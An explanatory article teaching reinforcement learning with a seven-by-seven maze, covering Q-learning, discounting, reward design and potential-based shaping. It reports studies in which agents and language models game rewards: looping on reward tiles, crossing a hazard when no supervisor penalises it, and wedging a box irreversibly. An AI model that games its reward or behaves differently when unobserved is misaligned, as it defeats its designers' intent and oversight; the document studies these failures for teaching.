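# Teaching an agent with rewards: maze navigation, human feedback and the gap between reward and intent

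## How an agent learns a maze from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to learn, by trial and error, which actions to take. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robots and language models. The name comes from psychology, although its technical meaning now differs somewhat from the psychological one. The designer decides what to reward and by how much, and the program has to find the behaviour by itself. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in their survey *Reinforcement Learning*, called the promise of this approach "beguiling" because it lets a programmer train an agent by reward and punishment without specifying how to do the task.

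The same division of labour causes a long-standing problem. The program learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and the reward is usually simpler than what its designer intends. This mismatch can be hard to find in a large system, but a maze of two dozen cells is small enough for anyone to work through by hand.

### The maze and its parts

Researchers often study learning agents in a gridworld. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes one as a grid of cells, similar to a chess board, in which the agent always occupies one cell and can move to the four cells next to it. The maze below is a gridworld of seven rows and seven columns. A block of wall fills the middle and leaves a corridor one cell wide around the edge. S marks the start, E the exit, dots the open cells and # the wall.

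```
S . . . . . .
. # # # # # .
. # # # # # .
. # # # # # .
. # # # # # E
. # # # # # .
. . . . . . .
```

The short route goes six steps right along the top row and then four down, for a total of ten. The detour goes six steps down the left side, six along the bottom and two up to the exit, for a total of fourteen. The agent can also take neither route and instead step right and back left between the same two open cells for as long as the attempt lasts.

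The learning program is the *agent*. A *state* is the information about the agent's situation that the future depends on. In this maze, that is just the agent's cell, so there are 24 states. If the exit had a lock, the state would also need to record whether the agent held the key. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. A *transition* is the change of state that follows an action. Moving into an open cell puts the agent there, and moving into a wall leaves it where it was. Transitions can involve chance. For example, Leike and colleagues built a warehouse grid in which one cell has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the attempt ends.

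A *reward* is the number the agent receives after each action; a negative reward is a penalty. For now, the agent earns +1 for the step that takes it into the exit and 0 for every other step. An *episode* is one attempt at the maze. It begins in the start cell and ends when the agent reaches the exit or after 100 steps, the same limit Leike and colleagues set in their grids. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. "Right along the top row, then down" is a policy for the cells of the short route, and picking a direction at random in every cell is also a policy. Together, the states, actions, transitions and rewards form a Markov decision process.

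The agent and its surroundings exchange less information than these labels suggest. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with an exchange almost entirely in numbers. The agent is in state 65 and has four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 units and lands in state 15. Later it returns to state 65 and takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 units and lands in state 44. The agent isn't told whether state 65 is a corridor or a dead end. It also isn't told which action would have been best in the long run, and this separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where a program trains on examples that include the right answers.

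### Return and discounting

An agent that took only the next reward into account would be lost in this maze, since nine of the ten steps on the short route pay nothing. The quantity it tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards possibly counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ rₜ

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. An agent that takes the short route gets its reward on the tenth step, after nine steps of delay, so its return is 0.9⁹.

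| Behaviour | Reaches the exit on step | Return, γ = 1 | Return, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 1 | 0.387 |
| One step right, one step back, then the short route | 12 | 1 | 0.314 |
| Detour | 14 | 1 | 0.254 |
| Back and forth for the whole episode | never | 0 | 0 |

Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discount factor γ in several ways. It can be an interest rate. It can also be the probability that the agent survives another step, so γ = 0.9 means a one in ten chance of vanishing after every move. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 10 with γ = 0.9.

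Changing γ can change which behaviour is best, even when the rewards stay the same. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with three possible first actions. The first leads quickly to a steady reward of 2 per step, the second takes longer to reach 10 per step, and the third takes one step more than the second to reach 11 per step. With γ = 0.9 the three are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly the best. With γ = 0.2 the first is best. An agent that maximised its long-run average reward, ignoring how long it had to wait, would choose the third. Knox and Stone (2014) say in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that designers who write their own reward functions rarely set γ below 0.9. With γ = 0, the agent counts only the reward for its next action. In the maze, such an agent would have no reason to prefer one move to another until it stood beside the exit.

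### Action values and Q-learning

To choose well, the agent needs to estimate the long-run value of each move. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. With γ = 0.9, stepping right from the start has a value of 0.387, the return of the short route. If the agent tries to move up or left from the start, it bumps into the edge of the maze and wastes a step, so each of those moves has a value of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. Stepping down has a value of 0.314, because the best thing to do next is to turn round and take the short route. The detour also begins with a step down, but following it to the end returns only 0.254.

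An agent with a correct table of these values can find its way without a map. It takes the action with the highest value in each cell and reaches the exit in ten steps.

Beginners easily confuse the value of an action with its reward. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this confusion first among practical pitfalls, and Reddig, Moon and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Unplugged*, an account of an introductory AI course at Georgia Tech, that their students often make this mistake. The two numbers differ almost everywhere in the maze. For example, the environment gives a reward of 0 for stepping right from the start, but the agent has to work out that the step's value is 0.387.

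Q-learning, an algorithm that dates from 1989, works it out from experience. The agent begins with a table full of zeros. Each time it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value currently in the table for any action in the new cell. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of what the move was worth, combining the reward just received with the discounted value of the best next move. The bracket is the difference between this estimate and the old entry. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate. When a move reaches the exit, no actions remain, so max Q(s′, a′) is zero.

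This example uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 and follows the last three cells of the short route, above the exit. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it happens to step down into the exit, which ends the episode. All its earlier steps earned 0 and led to cells whose values were 0, so they left their entries unchanged. The last step changes its entry to 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) = 0.5.

In the second episode suppose that the agent comes straight down the right-hand side. When it steps from the cell two steps away into the cell next to the exit, the reward is still 0, but the best value in the new cell is now 0.5. The entry becomes 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. The step into the exit then raises its own entry from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. If the agent walks the same way in later episodes, the values of "down" develop like this:

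| After episode | Three steps from exit | Two steps from exit | One step from exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the long run | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The effect of the reward moves back by one cell per episode. If the agent follows the short route every time, the start gets its first value above zero, about 0.0004, in the tenth episode. An agent that picks the highest entry will still choose 0.0004 over zero, and further episodes bring the value towards 0.387.

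An agent that always takes the highest-valued action can miss the short route. If it first reached the exit from below, the values would spread back along the bottom row and up the left side. It could then keep walking the fourteen-step detour for ever, because "right" at the start would still have its initial value of zero. The usual remedy is to make the agent take a random action now and then. Reddig and colleagues had their students act this out on a grid laid on the classroom floor. Each student walked through it once, as one episode of a Q-learning agent. A die roll decided whether the student explored at random or followed the highest value so far, and the student then updated the value written on the board for that cell. The students hoped to roll "explore" while the boards were full of zeros, but preferred to follow the values once they had filled in.

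Mathematicians have proved that Q-learning reaches the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. Kaelbling and colleagues call such guarantees "reassuring, but useless in practical terms", because a designer may prefer an agent that gets 99% of the way quickly to one that is certain to get there eventually. The maze has 23 cells besides the exit, with four actions in each, so its table holds 92 entries and an agent can try them all many times. For tasks with too many states to list, designers replace the table with a neural network that estimates the values.

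### The agent compares sums of reward

The update rule contains the reward, the settings α and γ, and the agent's earlier estimates, but not the reason anyone wanted the agent to reach the exit. The agent takes the short route because 0.387 is more than 0.254, and it stops stepping back and forth because 0 is less than both.

Suppose painters are working on the right-hand side of the maze, between the top corner and the exit, and the designer wants the agent to avoid them by going round the bottom. The reward is still +1 at the exit and the figures in the tables above don't change, so the agent will still take the short route through the painters' area. More training will only make it do so more reliably. To change the behaviour, the designer has to change something that enters the sum, for instance by adding a penalty for the cells where the painters are working.

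The back-and-forth movement is harmless for the same reason: it earns nothing. A designer who rewards the agent for entering one of those two cells, perhaps with a shaping reward (an extra reward for progress, meant to speed up learning), changes what the movement earns and may change which behaviour earns the most. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the 2017 gridworlds. In one of these, Boat Race, the agent is meant to travel round a circuit and collects reward from arrow tiles along the way. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping onto one arrow tile, stepping back and stepping on again. On the measure of what the designers wanted, it scored 12.66 on average, against 48.42 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which completed laps. Neither model was trained on the task, so the result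 doesn't test Q-learning, but it does show that an agent can fall into a two-cell loop in practice.

### Where the reward comes from

In the maze so far, the reward has been a *programmed rule*, a few lines of code that check where the agent is and return a number. The gridworlds of Leike and colleagues also use programmed rules, and many of them give +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step. Without discounting, the maze's short route would then be worth 40 and the detour 36. A programmed rule takes little computation to run for millions of steps and always gives the same number in the same situation. But someone has to be able to write it, and it can refer only to things the program can detect. For example, the maze rule could not penalise wet paint if no sensor registered it.

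The reward can also come from a person watching the agent. In Knox and Stone's experiments, trainers pressed one key for +1 and another for −1 while a simulated robot moved about a grid. Trainers need no programming skill, and they can react to things that no rule mentions, such as wet paint. But their rewards arrive late because people take time to react, and a person can watch only a limited number of episodes.

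Designers can make a limited amount of human judgement go further with *a model learned from people's judgements*, which predicts the reward a person would give and supplies it to the agent. Knox and Stone also did this. Their software fitted a model to each trainer's key presses during the session, and the agent learned from the model's output. Many developers of language models train them with a reward model fitted to human preferences. Such a model can score situations that no person ever judged, but it can score them wrongly, and Çağatan and Zhao note that a language model in training often learns to exploit the reward model's imperfections.

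Q-learning applies the same update rule whether the reward r comes from a line of code, a key press or a neural network. An error in r spreads backwards through the Q-table just as a correct reward does.

### Reward, intended goal and task metric

Knox and Stone distinguish two things that people often call an agent's "goal". The *learning objective* is what the algorithm is designed to maximise, for example the expected sum of future reward. The *task objective* is what the trainer wants done, which the agent does not know. In their example, a trainer wants a robot to come to her, so she rewards the actions that fit with coming to her and no others. Her task objective is for the robot to reach her, while the robot's learning objective may be to collect as much of her reward as it can. Knox and Stone report many cases in which the behaviour that does best on the learning objective does not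 do well on the task objective.

The learning objective includes the reward, the discount factor, and whether the agent treats the task as a series of separate episodes or as one that never ends. Designers can adjust any of these, and can get any of them wrong. Knox and Stone call a policy that earns the highest return *MDP-optimal* (after Markov decision process) and a policy that does best at the task *task-optimal*. In the maze with the painters, the short route is MDP-optimal and the detour is task-optimal.

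Comparing two agents requires a number, but the *intended goal*, meaning what the trainer wants, is not a number. People therefore judge success by a *task metric*, which they keep separate from the reward used in training. For their grid of 30 cells, where the shortest path took 19 actions, Knox and Stone based their metrics on the number of steps the agent took to reach the goal. Leike and colleagues gave every gridworld a second function, hidden from the agent, that scores what the designers want. They call a task a specification problem when this function differs from the reward, and a robustness problem when the two are identical.

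Another of their grids resembles the maze with the painters. The shorter path crosses a hazardous tile and the longer one avoids it. The visible reward includes a penalty for crossing the tile only in episodes when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it. All four language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested on this grid tended to take the shorter path whether or not the supervisor was there. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one, so the visible reward made its behaviour look about twice as good as it was.

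Hidden functions like these exist because researchers built the grids around them. Leike and colleagues point out that outside such tests, the desired behaviour defines the true measure only implicitly, and neither the agent nor the designer has access to it. The task metric then stands in for that measure and can miss the intended goal just as the reward can. Someone who judged the agent among the painters by its number of steps to the exit would rate the run through the wet paint highest. Counting the runs that reach the exit without touching the right-hand side above the exit would reveal the failure, but someone would have to think of the painters to choose that metric.

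A poor score on the task metric could also mean either that the agent hasn't learned enough to do well on its learning objective, or that it has and the objective is at fault. To separate these explanations, Knox and Stone had the software in their main grid experiments recalculate the values of all the states about 40 times for every step the agent took. This kept the agent nearly always close to the best policy for its current reward, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the objective. For the maze, calculating the returns by hand is enough. If the agent still walks fourteen steps after long training with γ = 0.9, it has not finished learning, because the short route would earn it more. If it does so with γ = 1, it may have nothing left to learn, since both routes return exactly 1.

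## Rewarding only the exit

A well-known textbook exercise illustrates the tie at γ = 1. A designer wants a robot to escape from a maze, gives it +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and has it maximise its total reward per episode. The robot practises but gets no better at escaping. The reader has to work out what is going wrong and whether the designer has really communicated the goal. The designer wanted a quick escape, but a robot that gets out after 90 steps earns the same total as one that goes straight to the exit.

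The designer was still following standard advice. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox tells designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and credits two standard textbooks, by Russell and Norvig and by Sutton and Barto, with much the same rule. A reward for reaching the exit fits that rule, but it is a *sparse reward*, given only for final success, so the agent may go a long time without receiving it. The reward is also the same however the agent gets there and however long it takes.

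### Step costs and step bonuses

A designer can make the return depend on how long the agent takes by discounting later rewards or by penalizing each step. The table gives the returns in the maze from the previous section, where the short route takes ten steps, the detour takes fourteen, and an episode stops after 100.

| Reward | Short route | Detour | Never leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at the exit, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
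| +1 at the exit, γ = 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1 per step, γ = 1 | −10 | −14 | −100 |

Both changes break the tie, but the step penalty makes the detour worse by 4 however far away the exit is, while the difference under discounting shrinks with distance. If both routes were 50 steps longer, their returns at γ = 0.9 would differ by less than 0.001, which an agent with noisy estimates could easily miss. The step penalty also gives a return that people can read directly because, as Knox points out, with −1 per step until the goal, the return is minus the time taken. An agent that maximises its expected return therefore minimises its average time.

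Getting the sign wrong does more harm than leaving the step reward out. Imagine that the designer wants to keep the agent moving and pays it +0.1 for every step, plus +1 at the exit, with γ = 0.99 and no limit on the length of an episode. The short route then earns

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 0.99⁹ × 1 = 0.956 + 0.914 = 1.87

while wandering about forever earns

0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10.

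The agent that maximises its return never leaves. For an agent next to the exit, stepping out gives a return of 0.1 + R, where R is the exit reward, and staying inside gives 10, so leaving is better only if R is more than 9.9. The threshold is the same from any other cell, because the agent collects the same bonuses on its way to the exit as it would by wandering. Restoring the 100-step limit doesn't help much. With R = 1, an agent that knew how many steps remained would do best to wander for 99 steps and leave on the last one, for a return of 6.71.

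Knox's general rule is that multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policies are best, but adding the same number to every reward can change them unless all the trajectories available from each state have the same length. In a maze the lengths differ because reaching the exit ends the episode. If a designer adds 1.1 to every reward to avoid negative numbers, a penalty of 1 per step becomes a bonus of 0.1, which gives the agent a reason to stay in the maze instead of hurrying out.

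### Finding the exit the first time

An exit reward can't guide the agent until it has reached the exit at least once. Until then its Q-table holds only zeros, so it moves at random. In each cell of the maze, two of the four moves lead along the corridor and two hit a wall. A random agent therefore needs 280 steps on average to find the exit, and reaches it within the 100-step limit in about one episode out of five, which is tolerable. But if the maze were twice as large in each direction, with the exit 20 steps away one way and 28 the other, the average would rise to 1,120 steps. Only about one episode in 200 would then end at the exit, and the agent would learn nothing from the others.

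Leike and colleagues had this problem on grids no larger than ten by ten. Their learning algorithms explored by making random moves, which the researchers describe as "not a very efficient way to explore a gridworld environment", and needed a lot of tuning to collect the visible reward reliably.

A step cost can also speed up learning here. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recounts a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of Q-learning in tasks with a single goal and no chance events. They argued that with a reward of +1 at the goal and a table that starts at zero, the time to learn a good policy can grow exponentially with the number of states. With a penalty for each step instead, a number of steps proportional to |A||S|² is enough, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. For the maze, |A||S|² is 4 × 24², or 2,304.

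A penalty for each step pushes the agent towards the moves it has tried least. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a table of zeros. The first time the agent steps right from the start, the update rule changes the entry for that move to 0 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −0.5. The other three moves from the start are still at 0, so the agent picks one of them on its next visit. With only an exit reward, the same step leaves the entry at 0, so the table doesn't record the visit.

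Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that a designer can get a similar benefit by changing the initial values instead of the reward. If every entry in the maze's table starts at 1, a first step right lowers its entry to 0.95, and the untried moves again look better. This fits Knox's advice well, since it changes how the agent searches but not its goal.

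Neither method gives the agent the direction of the exit. The agent still has to explore, and the square of the number of states is enormous in a task with millions of states. This is the main reason designers add rewards for progress.

Exploration can also do damage before the agent has learned anything useful. Leike and colleagues built an island grid in which a robot that isn't waterproof has to walk to a goal, and gave the agent a reading of its distance from the water. Both algorithms they trained learned to reach the goal, but with each one the agent stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. Neither algorithm had a way to use the reading as a safety limit. These mistakes are harmless in a simulator, but a designer training a physical robot would have needed more than 100 replacements.

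### Damage on the way to the exit

In another of the 2017 grids, a box blocks the direct path to the goal. The visible rewards are the usual +50 and −1, and the agent can push the box but not pull it. Pushing the box down opens the shortest path but leaves the box in a corner, where the agent can't move it again. Going round and pushing the box sideways takes longer, but the agent can still put it back. Leike and colleagues wanted the longer path, so their hidden score, unlike the visible reward, takes off 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. After a million training steps, both of their algorithms collected close to the maximum visible reward and ignored whether the box could be moved back.

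Much more capable systems make the same choice when they see the same reward. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave the box grid to two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The direct path earns 45 on the visible reward and 35 on the hidden score, while the careful path earns 43 on both. The models' weights stayed fixed, but each model planned its moves, saw the results, and revised a written set of rules for its next attempts. When the results included only the visible reward, both models ended with median scores of 45 visible and 35 hidden. If anything, revising the rules made matters worse, since one of the resulting rules was "Never move away from the goal's direction."

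Gallego then added one bit of information per step, warning the models whenever a move was dangerous. Both models switched to the careful path, with a median of 43 on both measures, and wrote down a correct rule about which direction of approach to the box was dangerous. So the models could easily find the careful path once they had a signal that the box mattered. The warnings came from the hidden score, but outside such a test somebody has to recognise the danger and flag it. When false warnings accompanied at least a tenth of the harmless steps, Claude's hidden score on this grid fell back to 35.

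Researchers have also looked for a penalty that covers side effects in general, so the designer doesn't have to think of each box. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a test in a grid containing fragile green patterns, with a reward of 1 for entering the goal. An agent trained on that reward alone destroyed green cells on its way. A second agent, trained with attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals, left the cells intact.

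Leike and colleagues describe a problem with penalizing an agent for differences between the world and how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. If doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent may avoid its task, or finish it and then bring about the bad outcome anyway.

### Risky routes

An exit reward also determines how much danger the agent will accept to save time, even though no one chose that level. In *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, Koenig and Liu (2000) compared goal rewards with step penalties for robots that move near traps, such as steep slopes outdoors or staircases indoors. They note that reaching the goal is often the main objective there and travel time is secondary.

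The maze shows how far the choice of reward can upset that order. Put a loose floor panel five steps along the top row, and let it break the robot with probability *p* whenever the robot crosses. The detour is safe. With +1 at the exit and γ = 0.9, the short route is worth (1 − *p*) × 0.387 and the detour 0.254, so the agent prefers the short route until *p* reaches 34%. Other rewards give very different limits:

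| Reward | Short route, if the robot survives | Detour | If the robot breaks | Agent crosses the panel if the risk is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 at the exit, γ = 0.9 | 0.387 | 0.254 | 0 | below 34% |
| +1 at the exit, γ = 0.99 | 0.914 | 0.878 | 0 | below 3.9% |
| +50 at the exit, −1 per step up to step 100, γ = 1 | 40 | 36 | −100 | below 2.9% |
| −1 per step, episode ends if the robot breaks, γ = 1 | −10 | −14 | −5 | anything at all |

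In the last row, the robot stops losing points when it breaks, so breaking on step five is the best result, and the agent would head for the panel even if the robot were certain to break there. A large enough reward at the exit removes that incentive, but the risk the agent will accept still depends on numbers the designer chose to encourage speed. To control that risk, the designer has to give breaking its own value. With +50 at the exit and −1 per step, that value would have to be −360 for the agent to accept a risk of at most 1% in return for saving four steps.

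### The reward hypothesis and its limits

The designer can fix the rewards for the box and the panel because the state can include the box's position and the robot's condition. With enough care, a designer could perhaps express any goal this way. Sutton turned this idea into a general claim, the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

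Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the claim mathematically. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and asked whether she can always find a reward that expresses it. They considered *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In the simplest version, Alice's task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if the acceptable policies, and no others, have the highest return from the start. They proved that for some tasks no such reward exists. The same holds if Alice instead ranks policies, or ranks particular sequences of states and actions.

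Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. The states could be two rooms, and the actions pressing a red or a blue button. Whichever button the robot presses, it moves to the other room. Alice wants it to press red in one room and blue in the other, and doesn't mind which room gets which color.

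The robot's return is the sum of what it earns in room 1 and what it earns in room 2. In room 1, always pressing red earns a total discounted reward of r₁, and always pressing blue earns b₁. In room 2, the corresponding totals are r₂ and b₂. The acceptable policies earn r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂, while the unacceptable ones earn r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, r₁ + b₁ + r₂ + b₂. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable pair would have a larger total, so no choice of rewards can achieve this.

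Abel and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent on an open grid must always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions will do. If the state is only the agent's position, a reward can favour going north, but it can't favour sticking to whichever direction the agent chose.

In the button example, Alice can reward red in room 1 and blue in room 2. The robot will then do something she accepts, and the reward leaves out only that she would be equally happy with the other arrangement. Tasks that a reward can't fully express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets a reward could express.

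They also gave an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tried it on a small grid with a fire, where the agent's moves often slipped sideways and the acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the flames. Q-learning soon learned an acceptable policy from the constructed reward. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. However, Alice has to supply the acceptable policies, so the algorithm is of little use to a designer who turned to reinforcement learning because she didn't know how to do the task.

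In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues, including Abel and Dabney, replied by working out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as a preference between possible histories of what the agent observes and does, including chance mixtures of histories. A Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preference meets five conditions. Four are the standard von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. The fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, allows a step to weaken the agent's preference between two possible futures by a factor of γ, but not to reverse it.

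The buttons break the fifth condition. After red, Alice prefers blue to come next, and after blue she prefers red, so the first step reverses her preference about the second. Adding memory to the state fixes this. If the state records the last button pressed, Alice can give +1 whenever the robot presses the other colour, and the reward is Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a systematic way of doing this with a *reward machine*, a small device that tracks which stages of a task the agent has completed. In the paper's mining example, the agent has to do things in a set order and gets its reward at a marketplace, 1 if it has brought gold and 1.1 if it has brought platinum. The extra memory makes the state space larger, so the agent has more to explore.

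Some goals can't be expressed as a reward even when the agent has memory. Suppose the loose panel on the short route breaks one robot in ten, and the designer wants the fastest policy that breaks at most one in twenty. The best policy is to toss a coin at the start and take the short route half the time. But under any single reward, the coin toss has an expected return halfway between those of the two routes, so it can never beat both. Bowling and colleagues show that limits of this kind can violate two of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

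Designers can instead use several rewards at once, such as one for speed and one for safety. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that every set of deterministic policies, including the two for the buttons, has some combination of rewards that characterises it. But several rewards don't put all behaviours on one scale, so the learning algorithm needs a rule for trading one reward off against another.

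How much the limits matter depends partly on what counts as a goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a language for stating preferences. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all behaviours the same way. They regard the conditions set by Bowling and colleagues as one reasonable way to connect rewards to preferences, and expect researchers to find others.

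These theorems explain little of what goes wrong for a maze designer. An ordinary reward can express "don't wedge the box" and "don't break the robot", but the agents caused damage because nobody had put those wishes into the reward they saw. Abel and colleagues also proved a less famous result that is closer to this practical problem. They showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which maze Bob will enter before she can write his reward.

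## Adding rewards for progress

Animal trainers usually reward steps toward a behavior before the animal can perform all of it. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. Psychologists call this shaping, and designers of learning agents borrowed the word for shaping rewards, which they add to the base reward for the task.

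In the enlarged maze of the previous section, a random agent hardly ever reached the exit, so it had almost nothing to learn from. If every step towards the exit earns a small reward, the agent can learn from its first move. A dog trainer stops rewarding trips to the closet once the dog has learned to make them, but a program usually keeps giving the same shaping reward throughout training. The agent can then earn more by repeating the early stages than by finishing the task.

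### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the bicycle kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest. Parr describes the same fault in a robot footballer that gets a bonus for reaching the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it repeatedly without trying to score.

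A *positive reward cycle* is a loop of actions that returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward, so that repeating it pays. A designer can easily create one in the maze by giving the agent +0.1 for each step that brings it closer to the exit along the corridor, and nothing for a step away. The exit still pays +1, γ is 0.99, and the episode has no time limit. An agent that steps right from the start and back again, for ever, earns the bonus on every second step:

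0.1 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.99²) = 5.03

An agent that leaves by the short route earns the bonus ten times and then the exit reward. Its return is 1.87, the same as in the previous section, where the agent earned a bonus for every step.

The best policy is to walk to the last cell before the exit and pace back and forth there, which gives a return of 5.41. Someone watching might think the agent had almost learned the task. The designer would have to raise the exit reward above 4.87 to make leaving worthwhile from that cell. With a limit of 100 steps, the return for pacing at the start falls to 3.19, which is still well above 1.87.

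The bonus even makes the detour worth more than the short route. The detour begins with two steps away from the exit, which carry no penalty, and the agent then collects the bonus twelve times instead of ten, so the detour is worth 1.99.

A penalty for every step doesn't necessarily stop an agent from looping to collect progress rewards. In Klassen's example, each move has a penalty of 1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a net gain of 1 per loop. Without discounting or a time limit, enough loops will give more reward than reaching the goal.

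Language models now write reward functions too, and they can make the same mistake. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) states that its model-written rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which path the agent prefers. Bonuses given at every step are worse because they can reward the agent for prolonging the episode.

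### Paying for changes in potential

The obvious remedy is to subtract 0.1 for each step away. With γ = 0.99, one loop then earns 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001, and pacing at the start forever is worth about 0.05. The bonus and penalty don't fully cancel because the penalty comes one step later and is discounted slightly more.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found a form that accounts for discounting as well. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the base reward plus

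F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last. Such a sum is said to telescope, and for an episode of T steps it leaves only

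γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever path the agent took. An endless episode gives the same total because γᵀ approaches zero.

For the maze, let Φ be −0.1 times the number of steps to the exit, so the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the exit. The first step right adds 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.109 to the reward, and stepping back subtracts 0.09. The agent still gets an immediate sign that it is going the right way, but the extra rewards add exactly 1 to the long-run total for every behaviour from the start.

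| Behaviour, γ = 0.99 | Exit reward only | With +0.1 for steps towards the exit | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0.914 | 1.870 | 1.914 |
| Detour | 0.878 | 1.991 | 1.878 |
| Back and forth for ever | 0 | 5.025 | 1 |

Ng and colleagues proved the result for action values, in a proof that also covers moves with random outcomes. As in the Q-learning update, the equation for the best action values sets the value of a move equal to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next move. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides gives the same equation for the shaped task, so each action value there is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the actions keep their order. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original one.

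### Why the formula is necessary

Ng and colleagues also showed that their form is necessary. Any other added reward may lead to a worse policy "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. This is because an added reward that does not come from a potential can give different totals to two paths from the same state. Suppose the totals differ by 0.3. In some possible task, the path with the smaller bonus is better by 0.2 on the base reward, so the bonus makes the agent choose the wrong path.

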